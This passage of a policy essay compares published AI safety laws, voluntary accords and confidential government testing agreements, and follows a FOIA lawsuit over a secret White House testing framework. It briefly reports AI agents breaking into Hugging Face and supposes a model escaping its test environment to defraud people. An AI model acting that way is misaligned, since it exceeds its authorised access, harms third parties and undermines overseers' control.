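A defender of private agreements can reply that a memorandum with CAISI is not a law. It applies only to a company that has read and signed it, and governments keep parts of many contracts confidential. Fuller worried largely about people who had to obey rules they could not know, so this is a good reply as far as the developer is concerned.

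The public has an interest in reading the terms of private safety agreements. In *The Repugnance of Secret Law* (2009), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that secret law wrongs citizens even when it does not upset their plans, because they can no longer know what kind of state they belong to. An agreement about who tests a dangerous model, and what happens afterwards, is part of how a government protects its citizens, so they have some claim to read it even though they never signed it.

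Other writers accept that some secrecy will remain. In *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015), the legal scholar Dakota Rudesill proposed limits on it, including a ban on secret criminal law, public notice whenever the government creates a secret rule, and a presumed date for publishing that rule. The White House framework would meet the notice requirement, since officials announced that it was finished, but it has no known publication date.

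The need for publicity is therefore a very strong argument against a secret rule that developers must obey, and a weaker one against a memorandum negotiated with one company. The White House framework, a voluntary text for a whole industry, falls between the two. A rule can be public without the government publishing everything it learns under it. For example, S.B. 53 is a public law, but it exempts incident reports from California's public records act.

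### Equal treatment, authority and durability

A voluntary system can put a careful company at a disadvantage. If one developer delays a model for two weeks of testing and its rival does not, the rival gets the customers. Supporters of binding rules want both companies to bear the same burden. They also want both to report the same facts, so that researchers can compare their risk assessments.

S.B. 53 achieves this only in part, because each company writes its own framework. The developer in the example above broke the law by skipping a specific test, but a rival that had promised only "appropriate testing" would be much harder to catch. The law may therefore reward vague promises. New York asks for more detail, and in May 2026 State Senator Gounardes introduced *S. 10456* (2026), a bill to set minimum standards for the frameworks.

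Supporters also stress that an elected body has approved the duty. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Senator Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, described its aim as "setting clear expectations for transparency, accountability and public safety." Legislators vote in public and can lose their seats over it, while the officials who negotiate CAISI's agreements don't face voters, and Congress has not voted on the terms.

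Companies can also win large concessions while a rule is being legislated, but outsiders can see what changed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, S.B. 53's backers responded to opposition by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. CSIS reports that New York's legislators also removed mandatory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition.

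A statute should also outlast the people who made it. New managers cannot withdraw their company from S.B. 53, and a new governor cannot repeal it without the legislature, although a new attorney general could decide not to bring cases. The 10^26 threshold is a small example. As DLA Piper notes, it also appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the threshold is now law in three states.

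State laws are more vulnerable to federal action. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. Congress had already considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws and dropped it. S.B. 53 also does not apply to the extent that federal law overrides it or that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract with a developer, so a private agreement could in principle displace part of the statute.

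### Proposals for mandatory federal testing

A federal law could combine a published duty with the early access that CAISI now gets by agreement. Some developers favour such a law. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September 2026 (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). It had published a detailed blueprint three months earlier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines that blueprint clause by clause.

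Under the blueprint, Congress would first build up CAISI's staff, funding and computing facilities, then require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, a major change from the present agreements.

CAISI would not be able to block a release. It would have to finish each evaluation by a deadline set in the law, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose the deadline were 30 days and CAISI had enough staff for two evaluations at once. If four developers submitted models in the same week, two of the models could reach the public untested.

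Khan thinks the soundness of the whole design depends on this deadline rule, because the requirement would have the least effect when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She finds the design weakest on the worst risks, where it relies on disclosure and later liability, since a court case after a biological attack would not undo the attack. But she accepts the principle behind OpenAI's choice, that no single government office should control what companies may release.

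Anthropic gave a different answer eight days after OpenAI. According to Khan, its proposal would set up testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. So two leading American developers publicly accept compulsory testing but disagree about who should make the final decision. Their support weakens the claim that companies will cooperate only in private, although a company can support a law in general and still fight over its details.

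OpenAI's plan would also serve its own interests. It would combine the main parts of the three state laws into one federal law and then bar states from regulating the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could easily do this in the wrong order. Overriding state laws takes one clause, while building tests for loss of control, or for AI that speeds up its own development, could take years. If the clause took effect first, S.B. 53 would stop applying before its replacement was in place.

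Much of the rest would depend on funding. Khan estimates that a draft House bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times the allocation the Associated Press reported. She expects the main costs to be expert staff, whom AI companies can pay far more, and computers cleared for classified work.

### Old thresholds, many states and small agencies

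Critics argue that legislation cannot keep up with AI. A threshold of 10^26 operations may miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently, and California's legislature acknowledged in S.B. 53 that models behind the frontier could pose catastrophic risks in future. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. New York's new office can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements.

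The laws reduce this problem by putting the technical detail in company frameworks. A developer can add or remove a test without waiting for legislators, so the frameworks are flexible but don't give the public a fixed standard. If Congress let CAISI set binding test requirements, each change would need public comment, which Khan finds missing from OpenAI's blueprint. Public comment limits the influence of the companies that would otherwise be the agency's main advisers.

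Companies also complain that they face a different law in each state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". The phrase fits American AI law as a whole, since states have introduced hundreds of AI bills, but it fits the frontier safety laws less well because they share definitions, thresholds and most duties. Governor Newsom encouraged this overlap when he signed S.B. 53 and called it a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). California allows 15 days for an ordinary incident report and the other two states allow 72 hours, so a developer that reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The developer would still have to deal with separate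 forms, fees and regulators, and the burden would grow if Michigan and Massachusetts passed their own bills.

The lack of technical staff is harder to answer. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling fires and earthquakes. New York chose its financial regulator, where developers' fees will pay for a new office, according to New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. This gives the office a steadier income than CAISI has, but it will still have to hire from the same small pool of experts.

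### Whether the laws require only paperwork

Lekas's complaint about "measurable standards" came from an industry group, but safety advocates could make it too. A developer can satisfy S.B. 53 by writing a framework, following it and publishing reports. No state law requires a model to pass a test. Khan makes a similar point about the transparency rules in OpenAI's blueprint, under which a company would write the framework and the report and decide what to leave out.

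Illinois has tried to address this with audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the change a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The version that the state senate passed, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out how an audit works:

- the developer hires an auditor each year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other;
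- the developer may pay for the work but may not make payment depend on the result;
- the auditor sees unredacted documents, if necessary only on the company's premises;
- the auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls;
- the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

In the earlier example, an auditor with access to the company's records should notice that the biologists never came, which is a real improvement on waiting for an employee to speak up. But the auditor checks the company against its legal duties and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, and Khan argues that few firms are yet qualified to do the work. She suggests that because the country has only about five frontier developers,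 government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent.

Another bill from Senator Gounardes, New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), would go somewhat further. Auditors would also check whether a company's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements contradicted the evidence. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited auditors.

The paperwork is still useful, because a company that must describe its tests in public, under a ban on misleading statements, takes a legal risk if it exaggerates them. Published rules can also go well beyond paperwork. Under the EU's law, the Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model and fine it if it refuses. The objection therefore applies more to the laws American legislators have been willing to pass than to published law in general.

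## The case for published commitments that companies join by choice

A government can publish a safety commitment and let each company choose whether to join, as with the Seoul pledges of 2024. Governments have since done the same with a presidential accord, memoranda with single companies and an EU code of practice. One proposal would have private bodies certify developers who volunteer. Outsiders can read the promises in all of these, but usually not the test results, audit reports or company documents behind them.

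### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title reflects Trump's order the same day that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications (summarized by the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

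Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft does have a testing agreement with CAISI, whose five announced partners do not include Meta or Nvidia.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an article on a partisan news site, quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to:

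- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls as well;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

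Mondaq's legal commentary *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that banks and public companies already use this arrangement. It is meant to stop managers from being the only judges of their own controls. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. Mondaq adds that the text doesn't set qualifications for auditors, prescribe how they should test, or require companies to publish the findings. Without published findings, the public may have to rely on a company's own claim that it passed its audit.

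The Accord also commits companies to less than some earlier documents do. Its four points omit the danger thresholds and the promise to halt development that companies accepted at Seoul, and they do not give government testers access to models. The Illinois law already goes further on audits, because it will require companies to publish a summary.

### The dates announced in December

On 3 December, officials met the signatories again and the White House announced some deadlines. CNA carried part of the statement. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes one passage at greater length. The strength of the wording varies:

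| Step | Deadline | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed", in CNA's account |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | 31 January 2027 | "committed" |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |

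The weakest wording applies to the board committee, the only one of the four layers with authority over a company's chief executive. A company that tried to convene the committee by the end of January and failed would still have done what it said it would. The minimum standards have the firmest wording, but the quoted passages don't define the minimum or specify whether all six companies will share it. The word "internal" suggests that each company may write its own.

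The sequence is also slightly odd, because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check against. An auditor could begin with the safety frameworks that large developers already publish under S.B. 53, but the statement does not require this. The December deadline for the technical controls, which are supposed to keep models out of systems they should not enter, is only for announcing a timetable.

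Even so, the dates are public, so in January 2027 a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a refusal would be newsworthy. Outsiders cannot do the same with the deadlines in CAISI's memoranda.

### The memoranda that the British government publishes

Britain, unlike the United States, has published several of its memoranda with developers online. The first with a frontier developer was the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which the technology secretary and Anthropic's chief executive signed in February. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. The most detailed is the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), from December.

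| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal effect** | Voluntary, not legally binding | The same | The same |
| **Confidentiality** | No clause | No clause | No general clause; the parties must follow data protection law when they share data |
| **Duration and termination** | No clause | No clause | Runs for 36 months; no clause on ending it early |
| **Work with UK AISI** | Continues a research collaboration under an existing partnership | May expand an existing partnership, with a new programme for sharing technical information | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |

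The missing termination clauses matter little, because either side can leave an agreement that does not bind it. The missing confidentiality clauses are probably in other documents, since a company that handed over an unreleased model would almost certainly want written limits on who could see it. The Anthropic memorandum mentions the company's partnership with UK AISI but does not set out its terms.

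Most of the published text concerns other subjects. Google DeepMind, for example, will try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum, and British scientists will get priority access to some of its research tools. The short passage on frontier models doesn't define "priority", give a number of days or mention access before release. NIST's press notice about its unpublished 2024 memoranda did promise access before release, so outsiders learned more about the timing of access from that notice than from the full text of this published agreement.

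The memoranda are still good evidence that a government and a frontier developer can publish a bilateral agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed them despite having unpublished agreements with CAISI, so they evidently do not object to publication in every case. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed after Anthropic's text had appeared, when they could expect the government to publish theirs too. The UK government has continued the practice with its *Memorandum of understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities*, a 2026 agreement with a company that is not a frontier developer. The Australian Government (2026) also published a memorandum with Anthropic on the day they signed it. That text is a statement of intent without legal effect, and it allows the parties to make "separate arrangements" on particular subjects.

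Publication also helps when a company submits models for testing and hopes to sell to the government. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, taking part will neither help nor harm the company in future competitions for contracts. Readers cannot tell from the text whether officials will respect this term, but publication lets a losing bidder quote it.

The British texts contain hardly any detailed testing terms, so none of this proves that developers would accept the publication of such terms. The British government could find out by publishing how long UK AISI has access to a model and which versions it receives, while keeping the security arrangements private.

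### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is much more detailed than the Accord or the British memoranda. The AI Act sets out model providers' duties in fairly general language, and the code explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary and gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Providers that decline must still comply and show this by other means.

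The AI Office organised the drafting, but thirteen independent experts led it as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The process began in September 2024 and had nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which gave them more influence than most participants. The experts published three drafts before the Commission released the final text on 10 July 2025, so outsiders could follow the changes between versions.

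The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to providers of general-purpose models. A third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers whose models carry systemic risk. By 1 August 2025 the Commission listed about two dozen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act.

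Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory sends the AI Office three main kinds of document:

- its safety framework, without redactions;
- a report on each model, normally by the time it releases the model, with the results of its evaluations and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable;
- reports of serious incidents, with first deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the harm.

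The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in these documents. The public sees less than the Commission does, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries can leave out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken the signatories' safeguards.

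Keeping the rules public and the reports confidential addresses much of the case for private agreements. A developer can describe a dangerous weakness to the AI Office without telling its competitors, and everyone can still read the rule that requires the report. However, the office normally receives documents rather than the model itself. CAISI's testing is more intrusive, and developers might be less willing to publish the terms for it.

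### Certification by private bodies

The Accord leaves each company to choose its own auditor. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a public commission first license several private bodies to judge developers, based on their technical expertise and independence from the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards, and a developer could choose a body, apply for certification and undergo an audit every year.

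In return, a certified developer would be protected from some tort lawsuits, which seek compensation for wrongful harm. If a criminal used a certified model to defraud people, the victims could still sue the criminal, but they could not sue the developer for the misuse. If the model escaped from the developer's own test environment and defrauded people without a customer's involvement, the victims could still sue the developer. The developer would also lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

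Ball justifies this by comparing AI with other technologies that much of the economy depends on. A fraud victim cannot sue the telephone company just because the fraudster used a telephone. He also worries that tort cases would let judges and juries without relevant expertise set the first real AI standards. Critics can reply that a telephone company does not train its network to give expert advice, and that a developer can do more than a telephone company to make misuse difficult.

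The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient certifier. Under Ball's plan, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every company certified by that body would then lose its protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

This penalty might be hard to use. If three certifiers shared the five or so frontier developers that Khan counts in the United States, each would depend on one or two clients for most of its frontier income, so it could not easily afford to fail one. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence if several blameless companies would lose their protection during a lawsuit. A milder penalty, such as a fine on the certifier, might deter negligence more reliably because the commission would be more willing to impose it.

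Victims would also bear part of the cost, because the person who misused the model may be abroad, unknown or unable to pay. Ball suggests limits, such as full protection only for incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage. Above that, a court could presume that the developer took reasonable care and leave the victims to prove otherwise, or the protection could end altogether. These limits would preserve claims after the largest disasters but would not help someone who lost $20,000 to a fraud.

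Ball's plan would make the standards public but would not require the certifier to publish its audits. Customers would know that a developer had a certificate, which Ball expects to be quite valuable to companies that sell to regulated industries. But customers might not know how narrowly the developer had passed.

Two California bills included parts of this idea. Under the 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's S.B. 813, the attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself against claims for personal injury or property damage. The 2025 version of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's A.B. 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take reports of misconduct. It did not offer developers protection from lawsuits. Legislators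 often rewrite bills before they pass, as they did with S.B. 53, so these provisions are not a guide to current law.

### Speed and the path to law

Voluntary commitments can be published very quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The six signatories of the Accord did not have to wait for Congress. But speed depends on how much the text covers. The EU code took more than nine months to draft, while the Accord fits on one page because it leaves nearly every difficult question open.

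A published commitment can also serve as a basis for a law. Legislators can see which promises companies have already accepted and make them compulsory, as California did with safety frameworks after Seoul. Private memoranda are much less useful for this, because most legislators have not read them. The Accord's signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in time. Mondaq suggests that Congress could require internal controls and independent audits while leaving the technical details to companies and evaluators, which might stay useful longer than a rule about how to build a model.

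A pledge can also take the place of a law. After the signing, Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the Accord "a start". But Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes.

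An early sign of the administration's direction may come from its new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. According to Crowell & Moring, the group will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If the period runs from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline under the Accord.

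### Too weak or too exposing

People who want binding rules object that a voluntary commitment does not change companies' incentives. A developer still gains by releasing first, while other people bear much of the harm if the model is dangerous. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made this argument to NPR after the signing (quoted in Duball). He wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that drives developers to make unsafe decisions. The objection is strongest against the Accord, which gives a company little reason to comply beyond its reputation. It is weaker against the EU code, since the Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and against Ball's plan, which would remove legal protection from a company that broke the rules.

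Companies may fear the opposite, that a published promise exposes them to too much risk. In the Accord's first point, for example, signatories agree to "ensure" that their models do not hack systems in unintended ways. This promises a result, whereas many voluntary commitments promise only effort. OpenAI already faces a class action over an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If something similar happened again, the victims' lawyers could quote the Accord to show what OpenAI itself considered responsible behaviour. The Accord would not create a right to sue, and a court might give it little weight, but a cautious company would still prefer to make such a promise in a confidential document.

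The same fear can make a public text vaguer, because a company's lawyers will try to remove any sentence that could later embarrass the company. Officials can respond by offering companies a benefit, such as the EU code's easier proof of compliance or the protection from lawsuits in Ball's plan. They can also ask for less. Meta refused the EU code, which would have required it to send detailed reports to a regulator, but fourteen months later it signed the Accord, which requires no reports to any government.

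## What must stay secret and what can be disclosed

The case for secrecy is stronger for a testing agreement's tests and results than for its terms. The dispute over disclosure also covers whether an agreement exists, the threshold for coverage, and the decision taken.

| Layer | Main reason for secrecy | Main reason for disclosure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **That an agreement exists** | A list of participants tells thieves who has handed over an unreleased model | Customers and investors want to know whether the government examines a company's models | CAISI names its partners; the White House doesn't name the companies in its framework |
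| **Its terms** | Officials can bargain with each company, and the text may describe security arrangements | Outsiders cannot judge a promise that they cannot read | Public in statutes and pledges; unpublished for CAISI and the White House |
| **The threshold for coverage** | Developers could aim just below it | Developers need to know whether their models are covered | Public in the state laws and the EU; classified under Executive Order 14409 |
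| **The test content** | Attackers could learn from it, and developers could train models on it | Outside scientists could check whether the tests are any good | Detailed national security tests stay secret |
| **The results** | Attackers could use a flaw before anyone fixes it | The public bears the risk if a model is dangerous | Usually the company or agency chooses what to publish |
| **The decision taken** | It can reveal a result or a customer's name | Officials might favour some companies | Often visible only through its effects |

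The two sides in the lawsuit over the White House testing framework agree on much of what should stay secret. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety framework*, the White House argues that parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that national security tests may contain classified information. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, is suing for the framework, but its *Complaint* (2026) excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds from the request. It seeks the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for access to models.

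The states and the EU can publish their thresholds, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because that number doesn't help an attacker. A threshold based on hacking ability is more sensitive, but officials could publish part of it. For example, they could announce that a model is covered if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software without human help, and classify only the test and the pass mark.

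The Semafor opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends some secrecy, though it admits that the United States has no secret methods of approving drugs or testing cars. It argues that nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe, so the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of new cyber capabilities, which officials would want to keep private anyway. That is a good reason to protect tests and results, but it doesn't justify hiding how long the government may keep a model. Drug regulators publish their approval standards while protecting manufacturers' trade secrets.

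On disclosing results, Protect Democracy points to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another evaluation group, had published an analysis based on roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. So developers and evaluators can disclose alarming findings in detail. However, OpenAI invited the evaluators in, and everyone published after the attack was over. Like the security fixes of 2025, the example supports publishing results after a delay.

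Decisions can become public while the reasons for them stay secret. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive under export-control law. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 then became unavailable worldwide, which every user could see. At first the government allowed only "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Protect Democracy complains that the government published neither the partners' names nor the criteria for choosing them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

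### The dispute over the White House framework

The dispute began on 3 August 2026, when a White House official told Axios that the framework was finished and made the remark about not sharing unclassified documents widely. The remark implied that the framework was unclassified. This became important when the government later claimed that national security law protected the framework. The White House briefed selected companies on 4 August.

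The five Democratic senators who wrote in August suggested a public framework, with a classified annex if necessary. By 9 September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was also calling for the text to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The article treats secrecy as a competition problem too, because the large developers had seen the rules while the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

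The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, subject to listed exemptions. On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covered both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies find and fix software flaws. For each programme, Protect Democracy asked for the terms, the companies taking part or under consideration, and the legal authority.

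The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for the records. It had proposed its first FOIA rules only that March, in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026), where it affirmed a commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure". Protect Democracy treated the reply as a refusal to expedite its request and appealed. On 1 September it sued all four agencies in the federal district court in Washington.

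It also asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that takes effect before the case is decided. The motion was mainly about speed. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) proposed that the agencies finish searching by 15 September and either release the records or justify withholding them by 30 September. Its lawyers gave several reasons for the hurry:

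- the liability protections on which GOLD EAGLE relied were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them;
- new models were already passing through the review, so the records would soon be out of date;
- California legislators, investors and independent evaluators were making decisions without knowing the federal terms.

The second reason is the most persuasive for the framework. GOLD EAGLE's deadline could move, and Congress was already considering extending it to December by the time of the filing. But if developers release new models every few weeks, then with each month of delay the government applies the rules to another model before the public learns what they are.

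The two sides then agreed to narrow the request. According to Bot Mutiny, their joint status report of 15 September listed four categories: the framework's text, records given to AI companies and disclosing the terms of GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records on the legal authority for both programmes. The list no longer included a separate request for the names of all participating developers. Protect Democracy may reasonably have given up a broad search for names in return for a quicker answer about the text.

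The answer came on 30 October, and the government withheld everything. The Information described this as a refusal despite the September agreement. But an agreement to narrow a request doesn't necessarily include a promise to release the records. Protect Democracy's own complaint had asked for the non-exempt records and a "Vaughn index", a list in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives its reasons. The government supplied the index, which covers 30 records and 60 pages, and claimed:

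- Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 for the seven-page framework, which is dated 31 July;
- only Exemption 5 for a draft executive order on AI security from 24 May, also seven pages long;
- Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 for 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners, which fill the other 46 pages.

The public still learned something new from this refusal. The messages about trusted partners run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing companies for early access to a model five weeks before they finished the framework. The index lists no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. Bot Mutiny, which worked from the government's letter and index, found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed.

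### The claims of national security and privilege

Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Bot Mutiny reports that the government's letter claimed disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified only part of the document, such as a passage about the benchmark, or the official may have spoken imprecisely.

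They may also have classified it later. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification allows an agency to classify a record after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. A judge could ask when the classification happened and who approved it. The August remark alone probably would not defeat the claim, because it was an anonymous comment to a reporter, and courts usually require an official disclosure of the same specific information. Judges also tend to defer to the government about what would harm national security.

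Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or allows the government to withhold. Here the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to report cyber threats by protecting what they report. The act exempts "cyber threat indicators" (such as code that identifies a virus) and "defensive measures" when someone shares them with the government. A general framework written by officials does not appear to be either of these, and it went from the government to the companies. Some passages might repeat information that a company supplied, but that would justify withholding only those passages.

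Exemption 5 protects certain internal communications, and the government invoked three privileges under it. The deliberative process privilege protects the advice and drafts that officials produce before a decision, the presidential communications privilege protects the president's decision-making, and the attorney-client privilege protects legal advice. The draft order from May fits this exemption well because officials were still discussing it and, according to the index, it included discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The framework fits less well because a White House official had announced that it was finished, and the White House had presented it to companies that might join.

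Even a valid exemption may cover only part of a document. In a FOIA case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado restated the usual rule that an agency must release the non-exempt parts unless they are "inextricably intertwined" with the exempt ones. The government claims that it cannot reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. That claim is hard to believe for the framework, because the executive order had already made some of its main features public, including the 30-day limit on access.

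According to news reports cited by Protect Democracy, the government would also hold a covered model in a high-security environment, log access to it and restrict the developer's own employees from using it during the review. A developer would want to know about the restriction on its employees before joining, and the government could confirm it without identifying the building or the computers.

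### The argument about working law

Protect Democracy could also argue that the framework is "working law", a term for the rules and policies an agency actually applies. FOIA requires agencies to make public the policy statements they have adopted, and courts have refused to let agencies use Exemption 5 to keep those statements secret. Protect Democracy's injunction motion concerned speed, so this argument would matter mainly later, when the court considers the exemptions.

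The leading case is *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). Sears wanted memoranda in which National Labor Relations Board officials explained their decisions on whether to bring complaints against employers or unions. The Supreme Court ordered the release of memoranda that ended a case, because they were final decisions and gave the reasons for them. It let the board withhold those that began a case, because the board's lawyers would still have to argue the case. This distinction suggests that the public should be able to read a finished framework but not the drafts or advice that led to it.

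The government could reply that the framework is voluntary and so isn't law. This has some force, since a developer that never joins breaks no rule. But FOIA's publication duty also covers statements of policy, which often bind nobody. Mondaq's commentary *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* also warns that participation may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks harm to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds. After the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June, other developers had reason to take that risk seriously.

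*Center for Effective Government v. U.S. Department of State* (2013) is a closer precedent. A federal judge in Washington ordered the release of a presidential directive on global development, which was unclassified and had been circulated widely within the government to guide officials' work. The judge rejected the administration's argument that the directive was a confidential presidential communication, and criticised the idea of governing by secret law. Her decision does not bind other judges, but it shows that the privilege for presidential communications may not protect a final policy that many people need to follow.

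The working law argument does not defeat every exemption. If the judge accepted that the whole framework was properly classified, the government could withhold it under Exemption 1 even if it was clearly working law. Protect Democracy therefore needs to defeat every exemption claimed for a passage before the government has to release it.

### When the government must ask the company

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. The government claims this exemption for the 28 messages about trusted partners. According to Bot Mutiny, the government justifies this by saying that developers submitted confidential customer lists and that officials derived the partners from those lists.

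The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to claim in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much money individual shops received through the federal food stamp programme. For decades, courts had usually asked whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

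A developer's full customer list could easily pass this test. The government's choice of which customers on the list may use a powerful model is different, because the developer did not make that decision. However, if a developer submits the names of 40 customers and officials approve 12, the officials cannot publish the 12 names without revealing 12 of the developer's customers.

Security is another reason to withhold the partners' names. If a regional power company had early access to a model that could find flaws in industrial software, thieves might attack the company to get the model. Officials could still disclose the criteria for choosing partners, such as that they must operate critical infrastructure and meet certain security standards.

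Under Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, agencies must generally consult a company before releasing its confidential commercial information. The process has several steps:

1. The agency tells the company that someone has requested the information.
2. The company gets a reasonable time to object and give reasons.
3. The agency considers the objection and makes its own decision.
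4. If it decides to release the information, it tells the company why and gives a date, so that the company has time to go to court.
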